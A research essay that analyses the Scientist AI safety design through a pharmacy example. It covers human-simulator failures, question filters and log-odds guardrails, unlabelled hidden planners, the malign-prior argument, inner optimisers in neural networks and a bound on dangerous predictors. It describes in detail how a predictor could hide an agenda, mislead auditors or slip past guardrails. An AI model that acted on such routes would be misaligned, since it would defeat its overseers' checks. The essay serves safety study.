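A labelled variable for the owner's beliefs would help researchers look for this failure. They could ask "Are the shelves short?" and "How likely does the owner think a shortfall is?" on nights when the model has evidence that the owner lacks. If the answers always match, the system may be reporting the owner's opinion. The researchers could also set the owner's belief to "the shelves are certainly short". The owner's belief has no effect on tonight's stock, so the answer about the shelves should stay at 9.6%. A jump would show that the answer depends on the modelled owner.

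Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. Some entrants in ARC's prize contest proposed training a system on extra tasks that involved predicting humans, to distinguish human simulation from direct translation. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample of an obfuscated human simulator that does badly on those tasks but still answers other questions by simulating a person. Similarly, a network could keep an accurate, labelled model of the owner that passes both tests, but compute its answers from a second, unlabelled model of the owner.

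Scientist AI has another protection, because its factual statements have to help explain the data. If its answer about the shelves copied the owner's opinion, it would not explain well why customers went home without their medicine. Such data push the system towards the truth even when no human has answered the question correctly. Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution, since a network could hold information that it never expresses in words.

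### Systems that avoid modelling minds

An older proposal would prevent a system from simulating people by restricting its ability to model them. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI that models minds only through an approved class of models. "Genie" here means a system that carries out orders, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided explaining behaviour by what goes on inside people's heads.

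Arbital gives two main reasons for the restriction. A very detailed model of a person might itself be sapient, which would raise the question of how the system should treat it. A system that understands its users well could also manipulate them. The restricted system might still be extremely good at engineering and other work with physical objects, but its designers would still have to solve most of the other safety problems.

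Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists the behaviourist genie alongside oracles, which only answer questions and may accept only certain kinds of question. Scientist AI is closer to an oracle. It is meant to model people as well as it can and to limit what users can ask about them, whereas the behaviourist genie's designers would limit its model of people.

Whether the genie could run the pharmacy depends on which models of people are on the approved list. If the list allowed only a fixed error rate for each person, the genie would put tonight's chance of a shortfall at 1.7%, like the system that stored only the clerk's reliability. If it allowed a goal with two possible values, the genie could reach 9.6%. A two-valued variable is clearly not a sapient being, so a list of simple agent variables might avoid that risk and still let the genie correct for the clerk's lies. The list would be less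 useful against a clerk who thinks about what the owner expects, because modelling that clerk requires nested beliefs.

The restriction is easiest to accept when the evidence comes from instruments. For example, a genie that designs bridges from measurements of steel has little need to model minds. But most of what a general world model could learn from is text that people wrote for their own reasons, and a system that can't represent those reasons will often treat the text's claims as true.

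### Refusing questions about agents

LawZero proposes limiting the questions users can ask, without changing the model. Access to Scientist AI would be restricted and regulated, but Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a public version could be safe with only two constraints. Users could ask questions only in factual form, and they could not ask how agents would behave. Factual form alone isn't enough, because a question about how an expert chemist would make LSD can be factual, and the answer would be instructions for making it.

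Named agent variables could help enforce this rule, but the designers would have to define "about an agent" carefully. The answer to "Are the shelves short tonight?" depends on the clerk's goal, because the goal affects how far the entry can be trusted. A filter that blocked every question whose answer depends on an agent variable would block this one, along with almost any question whose evidence comes from people. A narrower filter would block a question only if it asks for an agent's goal, belief or action. The owner could then ask about the shelves but not about what the clerk will write tomorrow.

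Even the narrower rule would exclude many useful questions. A doctor may want to know whether a patient will finish a course of antibiotics, and a pharmacy owner may want to know whether customers will stock up before a holiday. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves suggest asking whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how people and firms respond to it, and whether steering left would avoid a child crossing the road, which depends on what the child does next.

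One reply is that the ban is meant for the public version, so approved researchers could presumably still ask about agents. That would help a health service more than a small pharmacy.

Another way is to allow questions about outcomes and block requests for a particular agent's next action. The answer to "Will the pharmacy run out of paracetamol next week?" depends on customers' behaviour but doesn't tell anyone what to do. This would still allow most of the useful examples, but it wouldn't block every dangerous question. Someone who wants to make a drug can ask whether mixing two chemicals at a given temperature produces a third, without mentioning an agent. They can also pick out one plan from about a million with twenty yes-or-no questions.

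The danger in these cases comes from what the answer could cause, and a filter can test for that directly. Fornasiere and colleagues propose that a second instance of Scientist AI should estimate the harm from answering and screen out dangerous questions. Bengio and colleagues give a formal rule for such a guardrail. It compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it, using log-odds:

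log-odds of p = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm by a chosen threshold or more. Suppose a stranger asks on which nights the clerk is least likely to report missing stock, and an answer would raise the chance of a theft this month from 1% to 2%. The log-odds would rise from −4.60 to −3.89, an increase of about 0.70, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. A rise from 50% to 51% would add only 0.04, so for the same one-point rise in probability, the rule is much stricter when the harm is rare.

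This guardrail has to model agents itself, because estimating the chance of a theft requires predicting what the stranger will do. A behaviourist genie would therefore make a poor guardrail against human misuse, as would a version of Scientist AI that nobody, including the guardrail, could ask about agents. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to forecast deception and planning by others, and accept that its theories may include malicious agents.

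Limiting the effect of each answer doesn't limit their combined effect. If ten answers each raised the log-odds of a theft by 0.4, each would be below the threshold of 0.5, but if their effects added up, they would raise the chance of a theft from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, but whoever runs the system has to show that the individual decisions together stay within it.

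The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and the 2026 paper says that settings where it isn't need separate analysis. A pharmacy can be one of them. If the owner asks whether there is enough insulin for the morning, a 9.6% chance of a shortfall is a good reason to check the shelves, and a refusal might leave a patient without insulin.

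## Can a theory contain an agent that no variable names?

The safeguards of averaging over the clerk's goal, fixing it by intervention and filtering questions about it all require a goal variable. The porter who steals from the stockroom has no such variable. If a theory represents his choices somewhere else, for instance in the mechanism that sets the stock level, none of these safeguards will apply to them.

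The argument that this can happen has three premises:

1. The components that a theory doesn't label as agents must be able to express almost any pattern, or the world model could not describe the world.
2. A component that can express almost any pattern can express a planner.
3. The data and the prior may not rule such a planner out.

In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues require at least one theory in the world model to be correct. To support this, they make theories expressive by allowing natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. By the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step procedure, every known scientific model should be expressible as a theory. A theory is then a program, and the definition doesn't restrict the intermediate steps by which a variable's mechanism computes its value.

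A planner is also an ordinary program, so the mechanism for "The shelves are short on Tuesday" could compute the porter's best plan and return only "true". Whether good theories would contain such a mechanism is much less certain and depends on the data and the prior.

### The interpreter bound

Orseau and colleagues point out that a prior over all computer programs already includes interpreters for agents. An interpreter in this sense is a program that takes a goal, plans, and acts on the plan. Anyone can therefore rewrite an agent as a device by putting an interpreter in front of its goal:

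length of the agent written as a device ≤ length of the agent's own description + length of the interpreter

The same interpreter works for every agent, so it adds the same number of bits however complicated the agent's behaviour is. The rewritten version also makes the same predictions as the original. So if the interpreter takes 10 bits, the odds that a system is an agent rather than a device can never exceed 1,024 to 1, no matter how long we observe it.

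The bound also makes the verdict "device" less reassuring. If the observer's list of agents leaves out the right goal or the right way of planning, the best entry on the list of devices may be an interpreter with that goal inside it, and the observer would then classify an agent as a device.

The bound depends on a prior that counts only length. A speed prior also penalizes computation time, and an interpreter has to plan while it runs, so the bound becomes much weaker. But Orseau and colleagues don't penalize the computation agents use to plan, and if only devices are penalized for computation, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting each bit of a goal twice. A world model's designers might want some of this imbalance. If labelled agents could plan without a penalty and other components could not, using the labels would give a theory an advantage.

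### Where an unlabelled agent could sit

The pharmacy's first theory treated each night's stock as random, so the porter's choices appeared as noise. *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (2018) defines description length as the bits needed for the theories plus the bits needed to record their prediction errors. The pharmacy's theory records the porter's choices as errors and doesn't represent him as a planner. Bengio and colleagues require noise variables to be independent of each other, so noise that depends on whether the owner has left isn't true noise. An auditor can look for agents by checking whether the inferred noise correlates with anything else, such as entries in the owner's diary.

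A theory could also describe the pharmacy atom by atom. Some of the atoms would form the porter's brain and do his planning, but no variable would be called "porter". However, a network with limited computing power can't predict much from the equations of quantum physics, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the approximate posterior will probably rely on chemistry for larger molecules and on biology for larger systems. By the same reasoning, it should represent the porter as an agent with a goal rather than as a collection of atoms. This is probably the best reason to expect recognisable agents in practice, but it depends on computing power being limited, so it weakens as computers improve.

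A compiled table, which lists a response for every situation, can store the results of planning without doing any planning. But tables take many bits to specify. In the balloon maze of Orseau and colleagues, it takes 48 bits to pick out one of the 4²⁴ deterministic devices and 2 bits to pick out one of the four goals. Each extra yes-or-no circumstance doubles a table's length, so a table covering twenty circumstances needs more than a million entries.

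A table's length doesn't always exclude it from a theory, though. The 2025 paper allows a theory to include the parameters of a trained machine-learning predictor as a last resort, when nothing more compact is found. A million parameters of 8 bits each would add 8 million bits. If they saved a hundredth of a bit on each of a billion records, they would save 10 million bits and be worth including. The theory would then contain a block of numbers about as informative to readers as the weights of a Go network.

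According to the same paper, the prior will probably favour many small mechanisms with few variables each. Small mechanisms are easy to read one at a time, but an agent can be spread across several of them. Suppose a theory of the wholesaler has variables for this week's price, this week's profit, last week's profit and the direction of the latest price change. The price keeps moving in the same direction if profit rose and reverses if profit fell. No single variable looks like an agent, but together they search for the most profitable price, and they will find a new one if customers become more sensitive to price. The group therefore passes the causal test that each variable fails alone. To be sure of catching such agents, an auditor would have to test groups of variables, and twenty variables form more than a million groups.

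Finally, an unlabelled agent can sit inside a labelled one. The wholesaler's variable may include the goal "sell old stock" and a choice rule that contains a detailed simulation of a saleswoman who wants her bonus. When the owner asks what would happen if the wholesaler wanted to deal honestly, the model changes the wholesaler's goal but not the saleswoman's. The label is accurate but incomplete, and it might discourage people from looking for another agent inside it.

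### The clerk as an error rate

A theory can lose the clerk just by renaming a component. Suppose it has a "recording error rate" instead of a clerk. On short nights the book's entry is "not short" with probability 91.2%, and on full nights it is "short" with probability 4.7%. These are the averages that the clerk's goal implied after the two false entries, so tonight's prediction is unchanged. After a "not short" entry, the chance of a shortfall is still 9.6%.

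The owner now announces that every false entry will cost the clerk two units of value. With β at 3, a clerk who wants to hide shortfalls faces this choice on a short night:

Value of "not short" = 1 − 2 = −1

Value of "short" = 0

P(false entry) = exp(−3) ÷ (exp(−3) + exp(0)) = 0.0498 ÷ 1.0498 = 0.047

This clerk falsifies about 5% of short nights instead of 95%. A clerk who wants accuracy now makes a false entry about once in 8,000 nights.

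The announcement doesn't change the predictions of a theory with a fixed error rate. But "recording error rate" could also be a misleading name for a planner, a component that takes the size of the penalty as input, calculates what each entry is worth to a clerk with either goal, and applies the choice rule. The table compares the chances of a shortfall under the three theories.

| Theory | "Not short", no penalty | "Not short", with penalty | "Short", with penalty |
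|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled clerk | 9.6% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| Fixed error rate | 9.6% | 9.6% | 17% |
| Unlabelled planner | 9.6% | 0.5% | 99.9% |

The fixed rate does the most harm when the clerk tells the truth. The clerk writes "short" in the book and the shelves are almost certainly short, but the owner puts the chance of a shortage at 17% and may not reorder.

The unlabelled planner predicts as well as the labelled clerk, so checking accuracy won't reveal it, but the causal test of Kenton and colleagues can. A faulty barcode scanner doesn't become more accurate just because its mistakes have worse consequences. So if the "error rate" falls from 91% to 5% when only the consequences of an error change, something in that component is taking the consequences into account.

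One experiment isn't conclusive, because a table with a second row for "penalty in force" would respond in the same way as a planner. Testing several penalties gives better evidence. A clerk who hides shortfalls would falsify 82% of short nights if the penalty were half a unit, 50% if it were one unit and 5% if it were two. A table needs another row for each new penalty. If each row takes 8 bits and the planner takes 25, the planner is shorter once the table has four rows.

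Data from changing circumstances therefore make planners more probable. Suppose an auditor checks 20 short nights after the announcement and finds one false entry. Recording those entries takes about 67 bits under the fixed error rate and 6 bits under either theory with a planner. The difference is much larger than the 25 bits needed to describe the planner. But the data support both theories with a planner equally, so they provide no evidence about which name the component should have.

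The causal test also has to cover components whose names don't suggest an agent. An auditor who experimented only on variables marked "agent" would never test the error rate. The test also reveals responses only to the changes the auditor thinks to make. If the hidden planner represented the porter, who cares about whether the owner is away, it would not respond to a change in the penalty for false entries.

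### What a label is worth in bits

Since the labelled and unlabelled planners predict the same data, only the prior can separate them. Let c be the number of bits needed to write a planner into an ordinary component, and k the number needed to mark a component as an agent, which lets it use the planner the theory already has. If the rest of the two theories takes L bits, then

odds for the labelled theory = 2^(−(L + k)) ÷ 2^(−(L + c)) = 2^(c − k)

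The porter example gives a rough figure for c. Describing him took 40 bits from scratch, but only 15 once the theory could reuse its description of the clerk, so the general description of an agent takes 25 bits. If a label takes 5 bits, the odds favour the labelled version by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

That compares one labelled theory with one unlabelled theory. If any of a thousand components could hold the planner, there may be a thousand equally probable unlabelled theories, and their probabilities add up. The odds then fall to about 1,000 to 1, which still strongly favours the labelled theory.

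The margin between the labelled and unlabelled theories depends on the language in which they are written. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), changing the reference machine, which serves as the programming language, changes the length of the shortest program, and therefore the number of prediction errors, only by a constant. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that different machines still give different priors and predictions, even though the predictions converge as data accumulate. Convergence doesn't help with labels, because the labelled and unlabelled theories make the same predictions from the start. Only the constant separates them, and no amount of data reduces its effect.

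This gives the designers some control over k and c. They can make k small by building the word "agent" into the language, and c large by leaving loops and search out of the language used for other components. But if they restrict those components too much, the world model may no longer contain a correct theory of chemistry or traffic.

The margin disappears if unlabelled components can also call the planner, and programs normally reuse code in this way. If any mechanism can call the shared planner for 3 bits, c is 3 instead of 25, and the odds are 2^(3 − 5), or 4 to 1 against the label. Allowing only labelled components to call the planner may not prevent this, because theories may need similar routines for other purposes. A theory of chemistry may need one that finds a molecule's lowest-energy shape, and a theory of markets may need one that finds the price at which supply meets demand.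 An unlabelled mechanism that gave such a routine a goal to maximise would have most of a planner without calling the shared planner.

Selection against labelled agents can also reverse the odds. Suppose the designers add a penalty of s bits for each agent variable, in the hope of getting a world model with fewer agents in it:

odds for the labelled theory = 2^(c − k − s)

When c − k is 20, a 20-bit penalty on the labelled version makes the odds even, and a 30-bit penalty makes them 1,024 to 1 in favour of the unlabelled version. Banning labelled planners completely leaves only unlabelled ones. Because the data still come from a pharmacy with a clerk, the remaining theories represent the clerk without the label.

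Pressure against labelled agents can arise without a formal penalty. If reviewers send back 31 out of every 32 theories that contain a labelled agent, the effect is the same as a 5-bit penalty. A filter that blocks questions about labelled agents could have a similar effect if the developers then choose the world model that answers the most questions. The safest policy is to penalise planning wherever it occurs and not penalise labels, although that requires a way to recognise planning without relying on labels.

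### Malign hypotheses

In all these examples, the hidden agent corresponds to someone in the pharmacy. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a stranger possibility: a prior based on length might favour theories containing agents unrelated to the subject. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument in full. The Solomonoff prior gives shorter computer programs more weight, as Scientist AI's prior does with theories, and ignores how long they take to run. A prediction averages over all programs that reproduce the data so far.

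Suppose someone uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a person will type next. One suitable program simulates our universe from the beginning and reads off the typing. Another simulates a different universe with simpler laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings work out that someone elsewhere may be using the prior to make decisions. They simulate our universe and copy the typing to the place where the program simulating them reads its output. After predicting correctly for years, they change the output just before an important decision to get the result they want.

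The text of this second program consists of laws, a starting state and a place to read the output, and none of it mentions an agent.

Xu uses an invented programming language to show why the shortest route might be indirect. In this language, programmers must type every letter of a command ten times, but they can put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and run it with one command. The shortest way to write almost any long program is to use that command. Any safety features of the invented language are then useless, because nearly all the code runs in Python. A simple universe containing intelligent beings could offer a similar shortcut.

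Xu estimates that the description would be very short. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, take about 4 bytes in the most favourable language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a place to read the output, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for the total. By comparison, the data about an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. The beings could also concentrate on the few universes and decisions that matter to them, which Xu guesses would gain them another factor of a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.

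Of these figures, the one for the starting pattern is the least well supported. It is based on a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern in a related game that copies itself, and neither is anywhere near intelligent.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, identifies what the comparison turns on. Each program has to specify where its data come from:

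Direct program: laws of physics + starting conditions + location of the observer

Indirect program: laws of the other universe + its starting conditions + location of the simulation

The Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that its data come from a thinking being's instruments, and they might have come from inside a star. The direct program therefore needs bits to pick out an inhabited planet and a particular sensor. The simulators are interested only in places where someone makes decisions, so the indirect program needs no extra bits for much of that information. The post concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

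According to the post, the simulators would need a simple universe that produces intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late moment can take many bits. They would also need enormous computing power and would have to care about influencing universes they can never visit. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. The post tentatively concludes that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

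Their influence should also fade. Suppose a theory gives a 10% chance of interference at each important decision. After 50 decisions without interference, its weight has fallen by a factor of nearly 200, or 7.6 bits. Wei Dai, whom the post quotes, suggests that the simulators could keep their combined weight up by stopping each simulation some time after interfering and starting a new one from the true history so far. Xu also considers the objection that simulators with opposing aims would cancel out, and answers that one simple universe may dominate any particular decision.

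Some authors think the problem extends beyond the Solomonoff prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a trained predictor may come to treat its data as the output of a simulation, because it has learned to search widely for hypotheses and may find this one. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the original argument depends little on Solomonoff's prior and that a more general one can replace it.

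### Does a hidden agenda cost extra bits?

The 2025 Scientist AI paper responds to Christiano with what it calls a double penalty. Writing an agent's goals into a theory takes extra bits, and 10 extra bits reduce the prior by a factor of 1,024. A hidden agenda also uses computation that the network needs for accurate predictions, so the theory should explain the data less well. The paper also says that this threat needs more research.

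The count of ten bits is convincing when the theory in question is an accurate one with an instruction added. Suppose a theory of the pharmacy predicts stock correctly until 2030 and understates shortages from then on. If the added instruction takes 10 bits, the accurate theory is 1,024 times as probable. Data from before 2030 can't change that ratio, because both theories make the same predictions until then.

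But a theory doesn't need a separate clause for each thing a planner does. A porter who wants money and understands the owner's routine will steal when the owner is away, and nobody has to write that rule into the theory. Xu gives the same answer to the objection that malign programs must be longer. The simulators predict well for now because doing so serves their goals, so the strategy adds nothing to the program's length. The honest theory's rival is then a different theory, and its length can't be found by adding ten bits to the honest theory's.

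Bengio and colleagues require past and future variables to share mechanisms, so a theory can't use an honest mechanism for the past and a separate, dishonest one for the future. But a single planner easily satisfies this requirement, because the same mechanism can produce honest answers in some circumstances and dishonest ones in others.

They also argue that a broad prior should contain few theories capable of serious harm, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. This is true of mechanisms chosen at random. The probability that ten thousand yes-or-no outputs match a particular harmful pattern by chance is 2^(−10,000). But a planner that takes 200 bits to write could produce the whole pattern, and its prior would be about 2^(−200), which is still tiny but far larger than 2^(−10,000).

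The computation penalty is the more convincing half of the double penalty. No network could simulate another universe for billions of years, so the simulators' theory is of little use to a network with a limited computing budget. But this protects only the network, not the ideal posterior it learns to approximate. The 2026 paper's example of a suitable prior depends on description length, and its safety theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior's probabilities. It is a separate assumption that the posterior itself would be safe to use behind a guardrail. If the posterior did favour a malign theory, a network that approximated it more accurately would be more dangerous.

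Designers could also put the penalty for computation into the prior. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes an agent that earns its rewards inside a closed room and whose prior penalises world models for the memory they use. A model that also tracked events outside the room should need more memory than one that tracked only the room, so a severe enough penalty should exclude it. The result depends on this assumption about memory use, and it would be hard to transfer to a pharmacy, where the model needs to represent the outside world.

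A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes the simpler restriction of considering only programs below a certain length and running time. The total prediction error is then at most about the length of the best efficient predictor. Another commenter objects that the search might find a compact predictor that has goals of its own and could wait indefinitely before giving a false answer.

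A small calculation supports the objection. If the best predictor is 1,000 bits long, the errors can add up to 1,000 bits. Giving a probability of 1% to something that then happens adds only 6.6 bits to that total. The bound allows about 150 such errors and doesn't restrict when they occur. Even a pharmacy that could survive 150 wrong answers on ordinary nights might not survive one about insulin.

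### Would a malign theory show itself?

Bengio and colleagues reply differently in the 2026 paper. They argue that if a theory with a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. They also argue that the system would become more cautious, because a posterior that includes a malicious agent should predict harm from that agent, and the guardrail would then withhold more answers.

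This works well for agents who act inside the modelled world. If the best explanation of the missing stock is a thief, the Predictor should give thefts a high probability, even without identifying the thief. Answering a question about when the stockroom is empty then becomes riskier.

It works less well for an agent with an innocent-sounding name. If an auditor asks why the book is so often wrong, a system using the unlabelled planner might reply that the recording error rate is high. That is correct, and the auditor could easily accept it. The auditor would learn more by asking how the error rate would change under a penalty.

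Simulators of the kind Christiano describes are even harder to expose. In the 2026 definitions, a theory's mechanisms set the truth value of every statement, including "Someone is manipulating these answers." If the mechanisms pass on whatever the simulators choose, the simulators can set that statement to false and the probability of harm to a low value. Semantic anchoring heavily penalizes a wrong truth value when a statement has many connections to the data, but a statement about beings outside the universe has hardly any.

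Averaging over theories offers more protection than asking for explanations. Suppose the chance of a theft this month is 1% if the system withholds an answer. Honest theories predict that releasing it would raise the chance to 10%, while malign theories falsely predict that it would stay at 1%. If the malign theories have a share w of the posterior, the system's estimate is

P(theft if released) = 0.10 × (1 − w) + 0.01 × w

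A guardrail with a log-odds threshold of 0.5 withholds the answer whenever this estimate is about 1.64% or more. The malign theories cause the answer to be released only if w is above 93%. If they had half of the posterior, the estimate would be 5.5%, and the guardrail would still withhold the answer.

To reach 93%, the malign theories need about 13 times the combined weight of all the honest ones, an advantage of 3.7 bits. Although 3.7 bits is small compared with the length of million-byte programs, the malign theories must outweigh every accurate account of the pharmacy that the world model can express, all added together. This protection lasts only while the honest theories remain in the average. If a designer keeps only the most probable theory, to save computation or to make the model easier to read, the protection is lost, and a malign theory would need to be only one bit shorter than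 its best rival.

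## Can the network that computes the answers plan without showing it?

Suppose an auditor has read every theory in the world model and found no hidden agents. The clerk and the porter both have agent variables, and no "recording error rate" conceals a planner. The pharmacy's owner still gets answers from the Predictor, a neural network whose weights nobody has labelled, and the theories don't show how it computes those answers.

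The theories determine the right answer. After tonight's "not short" entry, the chance of a shortfall under them is 9.6%. If the Predictor reports 2% instead, the error is in the network and the theories are unaffected. A network that only approximates the posterior will inevitably make some errors. These errors become unlabelled agency if part of the network selects them for their effects, for example by understating the risk of theft on nights when the owner might otherwise post a guard. AI safety researchers call such a part an inner optimiser.

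A network could learn most of what it needs for planning by learning to predict. The porter plans his thefts, so a network can forecast him better if it can work out what a thief would do next. Planning is harmless if the network uses it only to produce such forecasts. But the network could also use it to choose its own answers, searching for the number that would lead the owner to act in a particular way. A dangerous Predictor might give the same answers as a harmless one on almost every question anyone thought to check.

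### Planning in a network that has no planning module

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained a network called DRC to play it by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good play but gives the network no model of the game and no search routine. DRC's solve rate rises by 4.7% when it processes the opening position ten times before moving. This suggests that it plans, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce similar behaviour.

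Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside the network. They guessed that the network would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. To test this, they trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these facts from the network's internal numbers. Each probe used only the numbers for one square and had 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. The probes predicted both facts far better than probes trained directly on the board, so the information was already in the network.

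Across the whole board, the decoded directions form connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the network started with a direct route and replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was impossible. Bush and colleagues also changed the player's actions by altering the stored plans, which shows that the plans influence the moves.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to individual parts of the network. DRC's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They inspected every channel by hand and found 59 "path channels" that store future moves. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means the player will push a box right from that square. The researchers then erased what different groups of channels had stored from earlier steps and measured the effect on the solve rate.

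| Channels erased | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The weights that connect these channels build the plan. Some of them copy a high number from one square to the next in the direction of the move, which encodes part of the rules of the game. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles contribute negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along a path. This erases the path's last few steps so that another route can replace them. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kind of channels and weights in four other networks.

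Ordinary training can therefore produce a search algorithm in a network whose designers did not build one in. This is weaker evidence about the Predictor, because DRC was trained with rewards for solving levels and the Scientist AI design excludes such rewards. Neither study tests whether a network trained only to predict Sokoban players would learn the same algorithm, although the algorithm would clearly help with that prediction.

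The researchers also had unusual advantages, because DRC's hidden state has the same layout as the board and it is fairly obvious what a Sokoban plan should contain. Even so, they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. A general Predictor would have no grid that matched the pharmacy's floor plan, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance what a plan to mislead the owner looks like.

### Never rewarding an answer for its effects

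A network with random weights has practically no chance of containing DRC's search algorithm, yet training produced it in all five networks that Taufeeque and colleagues examined. An algorithm's rarity among random networks therefore doesn't stop training from producing it if training favors it. For this reason, the safety argument in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues claims both that dangerous Predictors are rare and that nothing in training favors them.

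The claim about training rests on a requirement called consequence invariance. The objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions must not reward, penalise or rank a Predictor for what its answers cause. Training only compares its answers with the posterior for a fixed body of data. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, because those are facts about the world. For example, if a warning leads the owner to post a guard, a later training run may include that event as an ordinary observation, but no run may favour a Predictor because its warnings led to guards.

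The requirement excludes choosing among trained versions by the effects of their answers, as well as reinforcement learning. Suppose a vendor trains five versions, lends each to a few pharmacies, and keeps the one whose customers renew their contracts. That version may simply be the best at telling owners what they want to hear, even if each version's training was faultless.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition based on symmetry. In their example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor publishes the chance of a move up, and the published figure influences the move. The Predictor could steer the number towards +5 by publishing a high figure when the number is below 5 and a low figure when it is above 5. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this. Its answers must have the same pattern when up and down swap places, so any pull towards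 +5 would need an equal pull towards −5.

The definition still allows a pull towards 0, which looks the same after the swap. The design also imposes the symmetry on the training process, not on the Predictor it produces. If training can turn one starting network into a Predictor that steers towards +5, it is equally likely to turn the mirror image of that network into one that steers towards −5. Training therefore favours neither target, but it may still produce a Predictor that steers towards one of them. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

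### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. Its main theorem is:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms depend on the loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. Predictors with nearly the same loss form a band. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion at every step of training.

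Comparing Predictors within a band matters because training favours accurate ones, and accurate ones may well be able to plan. A preference for accuracy alone doesn't raise C_bad, which rises only if training favours dangerous Predictors over harmless ones with the same loss.

The proof takes a few lines. In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction before, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell, and an average over bands can't exceed that. The theorem is nearly a restatement of its assumptions, so its value depends on whether the two terms are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), goes further, claiming no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but it also warns that the case depends on assumptions and offers no absolute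 guarantee.

The main reason to expect a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of Predictors that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They present this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is of little use without that assumption. A network uses the same weights for every question, so a single fault that made it underrate one kind of manipulation could cause all 10,000 errors.

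### A worked case with 10,000 dimensions

An appendix to the paper calculates how rare dangerous Predictors would be in a simple geometric case. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension per question. All the arrows in a band have the same length, and in the "isotropic" case every direction is equally likely.

Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and the harm depends on errors in ten of them. Let v be the share of a Predictor's total squared error that falls in those ten. Its average is 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.001. Suppose a Predictor is dangerous when v reaches 0.01, ten times the average. The paper's formula gives:

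P(v ≥ 0.01) ≤ exp(−(10,000 ÷ 2) × D(0.01, 0.001))

where D(a, b) = a × ln(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))

D(0.01, 0.001) = 0.02303 − 0.00896 = 0.01407

exp(−5,000 × 0.01407) = exp(−70.3) = 3 × 10⁻³¹

This result is too small, because the formula has the two arguments of D in the wrong order. The same lemma correctly states that v follows a Beta distribution, here with parameters 5 and 4,995. That distribution gives an exact probability of 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is higher than the supposed upper bound. The error is easier to check by hand in a smaller case. With two harm-relevant dimensions out of 200 and a threshold of 0.1, the exact probability is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 3 in 100,000, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of about 5 in 10 million.

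Swapping the arguments gives a valid bound:

D(0.001, 0.01) = −0.00230 + 0.00904 = 0.00674

exp(−5,000 × 0.00674) = exp(−33.7) = 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵

The mistake doesn't affect the main theorem, which doesn't use this formula. A chance of about one in 400 trillion is still tiny, but the corrected margin is 15 powers of ten instead of 31, and several other factors can eliminate it.

### What can use up the margin

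The full version of the bound adds three terms that work against the rarity of dangerous Predictors:

dangerous fraction of a band after training ≤ exp(K_train + K_start + ln N − rarity)

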